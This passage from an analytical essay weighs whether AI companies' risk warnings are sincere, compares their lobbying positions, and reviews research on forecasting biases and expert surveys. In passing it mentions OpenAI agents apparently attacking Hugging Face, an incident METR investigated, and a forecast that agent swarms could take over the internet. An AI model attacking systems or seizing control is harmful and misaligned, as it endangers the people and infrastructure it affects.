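This makes it very unlikely that they invented the fear to sell shares. But someone can honestly hold a belief for years and still let self-interest shape what they conclude from it. Amodei now wants a slowdown, but he writes that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic was then well behind OpenAI, and by the autumn of 2026 it was ahead. A scientist might reasonably want extra time only once researchers could use it well. A chief executive might also find slowing down more appealing when his company is ahead. Both explanations fit Amodei's change of mind, and a better test will be whether he still wants a slowdown if Anthropic falls behind again.

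Amodei has also built Anthropic so that sincere concern and self-interest both favor caution. He says many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. He calls this a race to the top, and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If this works as he describes, a reputation for caution is worth money to Anthropic, as he intends, so nobody can infer his motives just from the fact that his caution is profitable.

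Sincere fear doesn't necessarily make a company cautious. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, gain a lead over reckless ones, and use that lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares this plan with an openly domineering call for America to win the AI race. He finds the tone very different, but thinks the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both the good side hurries to build powerful AI first. If he is right, an outsider who knows Amodei is sincere still doesn't know whether to be reassured.

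Events give some support to Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws. The leaders of AI companies had become "a monumental political liability" in Washington, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). Companies that wanted friendly rules have mostly met hostility. But executives sometimes try foolish things, and a plan's failure is poor evidence that it never existed. The companies may also have wanted something smaller. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies seemed to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety measures. The day after that report appeared, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

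### What the companies asked legislators for

A company's positions on bills are a better test of its sincerity than its essays, because a bill specifies who has to do what. In 2025 and 2026, the two leading companies repeatedly took different sides on bills.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
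| California's SB 53 (2025): large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025): similar duties | Took no position at first and worried about its breadth, then supported the final version | Supported the final version |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026): protects developers from liability for some disasters if they publish safety reports | Opposed it | Supported it |

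OpenAI's record in these years looks like an ordinary preference for light rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. A company that hoped to shut out start-ups through regulation would have welcomed strict approval, so the record counts against the capture theory. It is also hard to reconcile with the warnings. Someone who believes that AI may escape human control should at least explain why they then backed a bill limiting liability for mass deaths. The memo of November 2026 is closer to Altman's 2023 position, and it will be more convincing if OpenAI supports a bill that puts it into effect.

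Anthropic's record matches its warnings more closely, and on small firms it is nearly the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic praised this exemption for smaller companies. During the debate on New York's bill, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he worried about its effect on smaller companies. The legal website Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare young companies that aren't working at the frontier.

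A rule can also raise costs for large rivals. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so compliance would cost it little and might cost a less careful competitor of the same size much more. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill is harder to explain this way, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. Opposing it did, however, bring Anthropic some good publicity and make OpenAI look worse.

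Self-interest and fear are hardest to separate in the debate over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending them in July 2026. According to Willison, the company replied that it had never advocated banning them, while Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will get hold of dangerous abilities. But a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's main product from cheap copies, so the company would have a reason to want one even if AI models posed no danger.

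Whether Sacks is right about the law Amodei outlined in November depends mostly on whom it would cover. With a revenue threshold like California's, a hospital that adapts a small model for its own records would have no obligations under the law. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their guardrails. A law that exempts every small developer would protect competition without addressing that danger.

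The wait of 60 to 90 days would most hurt companies whose models already speed up their own research, including Anthropic. It would also help keep the leaders ahead, since everyone would have to wait. Amodei wrote in September that pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure companies and the government, but a trailing competitor could read this as an admission that pacing protects the leaders. In most industries an agreement between rivals to slow down would be an illegal cartel, and Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support.

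Sacks has his own test of sincerity. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval process. Anthropic has partly met the demand to slow down, with its evaluators and its six-week delay. If it went much further alone, a competitor would take the lead. A company that fears AI and one that is seeking an advantage would therefore both prefer a rule that binds everyone, so this preference doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

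Liability works well for harms a company can pay for. But a firm worth $400 billion loses everything in a disaster that does $400 billion of damage, and it can't lose more than that if the damage is ten times as great. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster, which is the kind Amodei says he is worried about.

### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

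A listener can use Bayes' theorem to weigh a warning without first deciding whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is grave, or odds of 1 to 4. The chances in the table are invented.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is grave | Chance if it isn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from an expert with nothing to gain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
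| A warning from a company that gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| A warning that costs the speaker dearly | 0.1 | 0.01 | 71% |
| Reassurance from someone who sells AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |

A disinterested expert is three times as likely to warn if the danger is grave as if it isn't, so the expert's warning raises the odds of grave danger from 1:4 to 3:4. The company would probably have warned anyway, so its warning raises the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 1.125. Yet many people who hear that Anthropic profits from alarm become *less* worried than they were before Amodei spoke. That would make sense only if companies warned more often when the danger was small, which could happen if, for instance, a company with a truly frightening model tended to hide it. Anyone who counts Amodei's warnings as evidence of safety has to argue for something like this, not just point out that he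 owns shares.

Reassurances should be judged the same way. Huang sells the chips, Andreessen invests in the start-ups, and both would probably say that AI is safe enough whether it was or not. On these numbers, such a statement lowers a listener's estimate of the risk only from 20 to 18 per cent. In September Sacks, an investor in the same camp, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic". His stake is a reason to change that estimate very little, but it is no reason to believe the opposite of what he says.

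People with a stake in AI are most informative when they say something unexpected. By the table's figures, a seller of AI who is usually reassuring would have a 0.2 chance of warning if the danger were grave and a 0.1 chance if it weren't, so a warning from that seller would raise the estimated probability of grave danger to 33 per cent. If a company that usually warns announced that the danger had passed, the estimate would fall to 11 per cent.

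*Pacing the Frontier* shows that the worry extends beyond the chief executives and the public relations staff. Twenty independent warnings, each as weak as the company's, would together multiply the odds by more than ten. But the letter's signers aren't independent, because they work in the same few buildings, see the same results and hold the same kind of shares. Their letter is therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand separate warnings would be.

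A statement against interest, such as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, is stronger evidence of sincerity. Hinton's departure from Google is a moderate example. He said he left so that he could speak about the dangers without considering how his words affected the company, and warning about his own life's work can't have been pleasant. But he was 75, had already made his fortune, and said he was getting too old for technical research, so he gave up less than a younger scientist would have. His warning probably belongs nearer to the first row of the table than the third.

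Coxon gave up far more money when he left Anthropic. He also said of AI that his former colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. This is some of the best evidence against the theory that the companies are faking their fears. If Anthropic were faking them, an angry employee who left would be expected to say so. Coxon instead complained that the fears were real and that the company was building the technology anyway.

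His resignation is weaker evidence about the danger itself than the third row suggests, because he could be sincere and wrong. The tenfold ratio assumes that one researcher in a hundred would quit in alarm even if the danger were small. If that number were five, because of temperament or worried friends, the ratio would fall to two and the final estimate would be 33 per cent instead of 71.

The number of people who could have quit also matters. If each employee in a company of 5,000 had a one in 1,000 chance of resigning over an imaginary danger, about five would be expected to resign. At least one resignation would be nearly certain even if the danger weren't real, so a listener would learn more from the share of staff who leave than from what the most eloquent of them says.

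### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

Treating a claim as false because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. The source is relevant when listeners have to take the speaker's word, but not when they can check the argument or demonstration for themselves. Suppose a lock salesman tells you that your front door lock is useless. If he then opens it with a hairpin, his commission doesn't matter, because you have seen the lock open. If he only tells you that burglars in the next town open such locks every night, his commission matters, because you are relying on his word.

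Outsiders can check some of the companies' warnings but not others. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody has to take Amodei's word that OpenAI's agents did something alarming. He also writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Much of the evidence for that is inside the companies, and outsiders should discount the claim until evaluators can examine it. His forecast that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months deserves no extra weight because it comes from him.

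Readers can also check Sacks's argument about fixed costs by reading the thresholds in a bill, and it isn't wrong just because he associates with investors. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with interests of their own have been promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", though he accepts that the well-funded groups on the other side deserve scepticism too. The story could still be true even if he is right about who spreads it. Giving something up doesn't make a person right either, so Coxon's admirers would be mistaken to treat his lost millions as proof.

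Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. That could happen even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely believes the company's warnings. The test of his claim is how many companies can still afford to build advanced models, and how much outsiders can find out about them, once the rules are in force.

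## What do hopes, fears and temperament do to a forecast?

Someone with no money in AI can still care a lot about how it turns out. A woman whose father has dementia may long for AI to find a cure, and a man with small children may dread it causing human extinction. Psychologists have found that such feelings can influence judgement, but the effects are often small, and some disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. Hardly anyone has tested whether such feelings influence AI experts. The best-known claim that they do, the "Maes-Garreau law", fits the data badly.

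People who want an outcome, fear it or have their identity tied to it face different temptations. Suppose Maria, Tom and Priya all expect AGI by 2035. Maria hopes it will cure her son's disease. Tom thinks it may kill everyone and hopes he is wrong. Priya has no strong feelings about it, but her friends and colleagues know her for predicting it. If they read a report that progress has stalled, Tom will want to believe it. Maria and Priya will both want to find a flaw in it, Maria because she hopes for a cure and Priya because her identity is tied to the prediction.

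### Farmers, bakers and electric shocks

Wishful thinking means finding something more likely because it would be good for you. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested this on 145 Oxford students, who studied charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price ended high and "bakers" if it ended low, and both could earn a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap was no smaller when the maximum accuracy bonus rose from £1 to £5. It was larger for charts the students found hard to predict and among the more confident students.

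The gap is less than 4 per cent of the scale. The same share of the years from 2026 to 2100 would be under three years, much less than the differences between experts' AGI dates. This conversion is crude, because people care more about curing cancer than about imaginary wheat, and AGI is much harder to predict than a price on a chart.

The effect may not be reliable either. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it in 2022 and found a lean towards pessimism instead. In *Wishful betting* (Lahav and Santo, 2022), which also used wheat prices, participants bet more on the outcomes they wanted but did not think them more likely. An older review by Krizan and Windschitl, which combined many experiments, found that wishes affected outright predictions but not stated probabilities. If the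 same is true of AI, we should be more suspicious of a flat prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 than of a survey answer that gives it a 40 per cent chance.

Engelmann and his colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had studied the wrong feeling, because they offered people gains instead of threatening them with losses. In their own experiments, 1,714 people had to say which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. People were worse at recognising the threatening pattern than the harmless one, as if they preferred not to see it. When the researchers presented the money as a gain, the wishful thinking disappeared.

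People in these experiments played down what they feared, whereas critics of those who warn about extinction often assume that fear makes them exaggerate. The comparison is limited because the participants could only wait for the shock, while a safety researcher hopes to prevent the disaster and so has a reason to stay alert to it. Bigger accuracy bonuses reduced the bias only in a task where people could see the pattern better by looking for longer. AI forecasters can't see 2050 better that way, so paying them more for accuracy might not reduce their bias much.

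Another theory is that people mistake their own excitement or alarm for a sign that an event is likely, so high stakes make any outcome, good or bad, seem more probable. This would explain both utopians and prophets of doom. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research behind this theory, and that attempt failed.

### Judging a study by its result

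Wishes can also affect how people read research. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for a child than day care. Half of them planned to use day care, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. Everyone read about two invented studies with opposite conclusions. One had assigned children to day care or home care at random, and the other had compared children from similar backgrounds. The researchers varied which study favoured which kind of care.

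The people who planned to use day care thought more highly of whichever method had favoured day care. On a scale where 9 meant home care was far superior and 5 meant no difference, their average rating fell from 7.72 to 4.89. The average for those who planned to use home care fell only from 7.89 to 7.17.

It isn't clear which group reasoned worse about child care, because someone who sees one study on each side might sensibly move towards the middle, as the day-care group did. The better evidence of bias is that people's opinion of a method depended on its result, but each group had only 18 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

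People may judge evidence about AI by whether it suits their plans. A student who has just borrowed heavily for a law degree needs the legal profession to last, so she may be too quick to accept a study in which AI slows workers down. A student who left law school because he expected AGI by 2030 may be too quick to find fault with the same study. The belief that little will change comforts people whose plans depend on it, and it can be just as wishful as the belief that AI will soon cure every disease. By his own account, Bengio likewise believed what he needed to believe to carry on with his research.

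Priya's temptation comes instead from what Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence so as to stay in good standing with a group that matters to them. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), he and three colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of numbers to interpret. Some were told that it came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. With the gun figures, people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Skill seemed to make the bias worse.

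That last finding is now doubtful. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the test on a large sample of Americans and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Reasonable prior beliefs could also explain part of the bias. Someone who already has reasons to think that gun bans work will check a table that suggests otherwise more carefully, just as a physicist would check a report of a perpetual motion machine. AI experts who defend a familiar position may be protecting their place in a group, or they may have started with different beliefs.

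### Liking a technology and trusting it

People tend to see technologies they consider risky as less useful, although many useful things are dangerous. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) explained this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risks and benefits from a general feeling of liking or dislike instead of weighing them separately. The link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Reading only about a technology's risks also changed people's views of its benefits, and reading only about its benefits changed their views of its risks.

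Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the reading experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Most of the result held up, but people who read that a technology's benefits were small did not come to see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link between judgements of risk and benefit, since people might be reasoning from one to the other.

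The affect heuristic may explain the views of some AI camps. Andreessen expects enormous benefits and sees little danger, while Bender and Gebru see serious harm and doubt many of the promised benefits. But a person could also hold either pair of beliefs for reasons unrelated to feelings. A chatbot that makes things up is less useful to a doctor and more dangerous to the patient, so anyone who thinks AI is unreliable should expect less benefit and more harm from it.

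Many other experts don't fit the pattern. Amodei both hopes for great benefits and fears catastrophe, and the superforecasters on the LEAP panel combined hope and worry more mildly. If AI becomes very capable, it could do more good and more harm, so people who judge mainly by its capability will tend to raise their estimates of both.

### Will AI arrive just in time?

Some people hope that advanced AI will save them from dying. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in the mid-2040s, when he would be in his late nineties. Such hopes led to the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict that a technology they long for will arrive at the last moment it could still benefit them.

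Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated the Maes-Garreau law in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people could upload their minds to computers, and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. She reportedly found a strong match with the pattern, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, but her survey was informal and concerned uploading, not AGI.

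Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and they calculated the difference between that date and the predicted date for AI. If the law were exactly right, every difference would be zero.

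Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is close to what chance alone might produce. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after each person's expected death, nine or ten would have fallen that close.

A second test of the law uses age. If the law held, a 30-year-old would put AI about 50 years away and a 75-year-old about 10. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and the predicted wait.

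These results refute the law as a description of AI predictions, but not the broader suspicion that hope biases forecasts. A 40-year-old who hopes AI will save him could predict its arrival at any time in the next few decades, not just in the year of his death, and he would have reason to prefer an earlier date. The database also mixes people who longed for AI with people who feared it, which could hide a bias among the hopeful. Testing for that bias would require asking people how much they want the technology as well as when they expect it.

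Hinton's outlook is the reverse of the supposed law. Galchen reported in the *New Yorker* that Hinton, at 76, told a class at the University of Chicago, "I timed my life perfectly," because he expected to die before the end. He has also said that digital minds can run again on new hardware after the old hardware fails. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," MIT Sloan quotes him as saying.

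### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern, with predictions clustering around 16 to 25 years ahead. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI in that range, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed clustered similarly.

One explanation is that forecasters choose dates that are safe for their reputations. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier blog post by Armstrong, describes a stereotype in which people predict that a new technology will arrive in 20 to 30 years. That is soon enough for predictors to get credit for raising an important subject, and far enough away that they will have retired before the prediction turns out to be wrong. This bias would not come from hope, and it could affect enthusiasts and pessimists alike.

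The cluster could also arise even if no individual's beliefs were biased. MIRI, the research institute that published the paper, later acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions than people who thought it distant. Someone who expected AI in 150 years had little reason to write an article about it. Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

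A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude, wrongly, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Many readers took this to mean that expertise was worthless here. Grace identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their separate figures for experts and others therefore need some caution too.

In large surveys, AI researchers' combined forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The LEAP experts' median in 2026 was also 24 years away, but the AI safety leaders' was seven. Readers who dismiss today's dates because AI has "always been twenty years away" are relying on a pattern that fit about a third of the old predictions and does not fit the newer ones well.

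### The mildly depressed forecaster

Hinton has offered his own temperament as an explanation for his views. In a May 2023 interview that Fisher and Severini cite, he said that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends very much on whether they are optimists or pessimists. He said that if you asked about the chance of something like a serious illness in the family, an optimist might answer 5 per cent and a pessimist might call it certain. A mildly depressed person, which is how he described himself, would say about 40 per cent and would usually be right, he said.

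He was partly joking, but psychologists have taken seriously the idea that sad people see the world more accurately. It has not held up well. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), by Dev, Moore and colleagues, repeated the classic experiment and found no such advantage.

Temperament also can't easily explain why Hinton changed his mind. He used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer thought so. His personality presumably stayed the same while AI changed. A lasting disposition is better at explaining why two people differ than why one of them changes his mind. His mood is also hard to judge from outside, since Galchen found him "cheerful and expansive" while he predicted disaster.

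In LeCun's account, a gloomy forecast causes low mood, whereas in Hinton's, low mood contributes to the forecast. Pessimists "just get depressed and give up", LeCun wrote, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. A survey finding that worried experts were sadder than others could support either account.

No published study seems to have measured AI experts' personalities or general values and compared them with their forecasts, so the size of any effect is unknown. Rosenberg and colleagues could only suggest personality as one reason why their two groups continued to disagree. In research on the public, Stein and colleagues reported in *Attitudes towards AI* (2024) that agreeable people viewed AI more favourably and people prone to conspiracy theories viewed it less favourably, but liking AI is different from predicting when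 it will arrive. There is some reason to study whether temperament affects experts' forecasts, because Engelmann and colleagues found that wishful thinking was stable in each person across many rounds and varied a good deal between people.

For now, attributing an opponent's forecast to hope, fear or temperament is mostly guesswork. The science writer Philip Ball dislikes both Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade and the warnings of extinction. Yet Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that many people who make such claims believe them. He criticises the claims themselves, for example by asking how Hubinger arrived at a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Hubinger can answer that question, but he could hardly prove that he isn't anxious by nature.

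### The mathematicians' warning

In June 2026 journalists made this kind of diagnosis about mathematicians as a profession. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had told governments "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. More than 150 professors backed it at its launch, according to AFP's report in The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), and the number of signatories later passed 2,600.

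The declaration's reasons go well beyond that incentive. AI can produce convincing proofs that are wrong and hard to check, and it can reuse mathematicians' work without crediting them. Companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can examine them. Grants and jobs may go to problems that suit AI instead of the most important ones, which could eventually let companies in effect choose what mathematicians study. The declaration also cites the use of AI in war and mass surveillance.

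Many reporters saw fear in the declaration. *Science* called it a "public cry for help", and several articles linked it to an announcement two weeks earlier that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the authors, objected in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He wrote that the authors had no advance notice of OpenAI's announcement and had been discussing the release date for more than a month. Harris (2026) explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the drafting had begun after a conference in September 2025. He says outrage, disgust or indignation would describe some of the authors' feelings better than fear.

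Fear and anger may bias forecasts in opposite directions. In experiments published in 2001, Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people judged risks to be greater and angry people judged them to be smaller. If that is right, a journalist who mistakes an expert's anger for fear will look for overestimated risks instead of underestimated ones.

Harris's denial doesn't settle the question, because people don't always know their own motives. But the journalists' main evidence was the signatories' profession, which is a poor guide to their motives. Rodrigo Ochigame, the author who told the *New York Times* that no technology would ever make mathematics obsolete, is an anthropologist. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, endorsed the declaration but had also praised OpenAI's products as research tools in one of the company's videos. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*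 reports that at a mathematics conference in August, some participants wanted total opposition to AI while others paid for it and used it in their research. Harris is no more careful than the journalists about other people's motives. His post opens with a joke that something in Sam Altman's psychology compels him to turn a children's story into a parable about AI regulation.

Events have since tested part of the warning. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, including a disproof of the longstanding Connes rigidity conjecture. In September OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The declaration, which states that it reflects the technology as of May 2026, does not say that AI could not do serious mathematics, but any official who took "Don't believe the hype" to mean that was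 soon proved wrong. Its complaints about credit, publicity and control would stand even if every proof were correct.

The declaration's most important claim for forecasters is that companies misleadingly use success in mathematics as a measure of general reasoning. It treats the idea that mathematical skill will carry over to other subjects as an assumption. Yet Jim Portegies, who convened the authors, told a Dutch newspaper, in Harris's rough translation, that AI's general reasoning does improve as it gets better at mathematics. People who share a profession, and even a manifesto, can disagree about whether mathematical skill carries over, which is the question that matters most for predicting AGI.

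## How do fame, media and close communities favour confident claims?

Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 50 are sure that AGI will arrive within five years, 50 are sure that it never will, and 900 don't know. A television producer who wants a lively discussion invites one guest from each confident group. Both guests may be sincere and well informed, but because of this selection effect, viewers hear two opinions that nine in ten researchers don't share. Investment and close-knit communities can also make confident claims, whether hopeful, dismissive or alarming, seem more widely held than they are.

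### What 4,260 researchers worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether public debate reflects opinion in the field. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a widely used online archive. About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and 4,260 gave usable answers (4.3 per cent of those invited). About 77 per cent of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

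In earlier surveys, researchers had mostly asked for dates and probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about benefits, harms and responsibilities, and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, some of which appear in the table.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
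| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

These researchers differ most from the prominent voices over extinction. Hinton and Bengio put it at the centre of their warnings, but more of the researchers named hype than extinction as their main worry. The researchers also differ from company leaders. Only one in four thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a smaller poll of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of the 475 members who replied thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

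Yet most of the researchers are not sceptics. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed, though the survey did not define the term. The researchers were also far more hopeful than the public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw them as roughly equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. In a 2023 British survey, 28 per cent of the public saw more risks.

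The 3 per cent figure is easy to misuse because answers to the open question show what comes to mind first, which is a poor measure of how likely or how serious people think each danger is. Over a third of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. The two results can both be true, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance and widespread fake news a 95 per cent chance may well name fake news as her main worry.

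The figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement. The team put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", and gave one about the eventual disempowerment of humans its own category. Adding those two categories, along with "alignment and control" and "advanced AI", to existential risk gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still about half the share who worried about how people use AI, nearly 25 per cent.

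O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should stop speculating about future risks and work on those that already concern the public. Their survey can't support that advice, because a danger may deserve attention even if few people put it first. They also have their own viewpoint, as researchers who study responsible innovation with public money. The findings listed in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) include the complaint that AI researchers "do not pay attention to social science research". The survey answers are more than two years old, and researchers may have become more worried since.

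In another survey, summarised by O'Donovan's team, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41 per cent, saw both as high, compared with 21 per cent of the public. This suggests that public debate leaves out a common view among AI scientists, since a producer who needs one guest for AI and one against it has no obvious place for people who hold it.

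### Hedgehogs, foxes and airtime

If the media chose the most accurate experts, it wouldn't matter much that those experts were unusual. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether fame goes with accuracy by running forecasting tournaments from 1984 to 2003. As he recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts, including professors, officials and journalists, made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. He checked the predictions against what happened, and compared their accuracy with that of chance and of simple rules such as assuming that present trends would continue.

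The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* often forecast only slightly better than chance and usually did worse than simple rules. Those with the highest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said events that experts gave a 90 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

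Thinking style predicted accuracy better than credentials or political ideology did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two kinds of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, such as Marxism or free markets, and "foxes" combine several ideas and doubt all of them a little. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write in their Cato Unbound essay, *About this Issue* (2011), that hedgehogs were more likely to call an event certain or impossible, and to say "moreover" where a fox would say "however". The foxes had modest predictive skill, but the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

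Enthusiasts and pessimists both overestimated how likely their scenarios were. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes ten-year forecasts by "boomsters", who gave rosy scenarios a 65 per cent chance, but only 15 per cent came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak scenarios a 70 per cent chance, and 12 per cent came true.

Tetlock offers two explanations for the link between fame and inaccuracy. One is a selection effect, in which editors prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who says coups are rare. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which experts who want to be invited back are tempted to claim more than they know. His results don't show how much each contributes.

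Hedgehogs also keep their reputations despite their mistakes because people remember their successes. Suppose two experts assess 100 possible upheavals, of which 10 will happen. One gives every upheaval a 90 per cent chance and the other gives every one 10 per cent. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The bold expert scores 0.73 and the cautious one 0.09, but only the bold expert can truthfully claim to have predicted ten upheavals. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that hedgehogs are over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions, although they do worse on average.

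Audiences may not mind when pundits forecast badly. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, argues that people use pundits for entertainment, for something to discuss with friends, and to associate themselves with impressive minds. Hedgehogs, the pundits who explain events through one big idea, serve those purposes better because they are easier to classify. Hanson adds that firms often prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver, because such managers push their teams harder. If he is right, some of the habits that make someone good at running an AI company may also make their forecasts worse.

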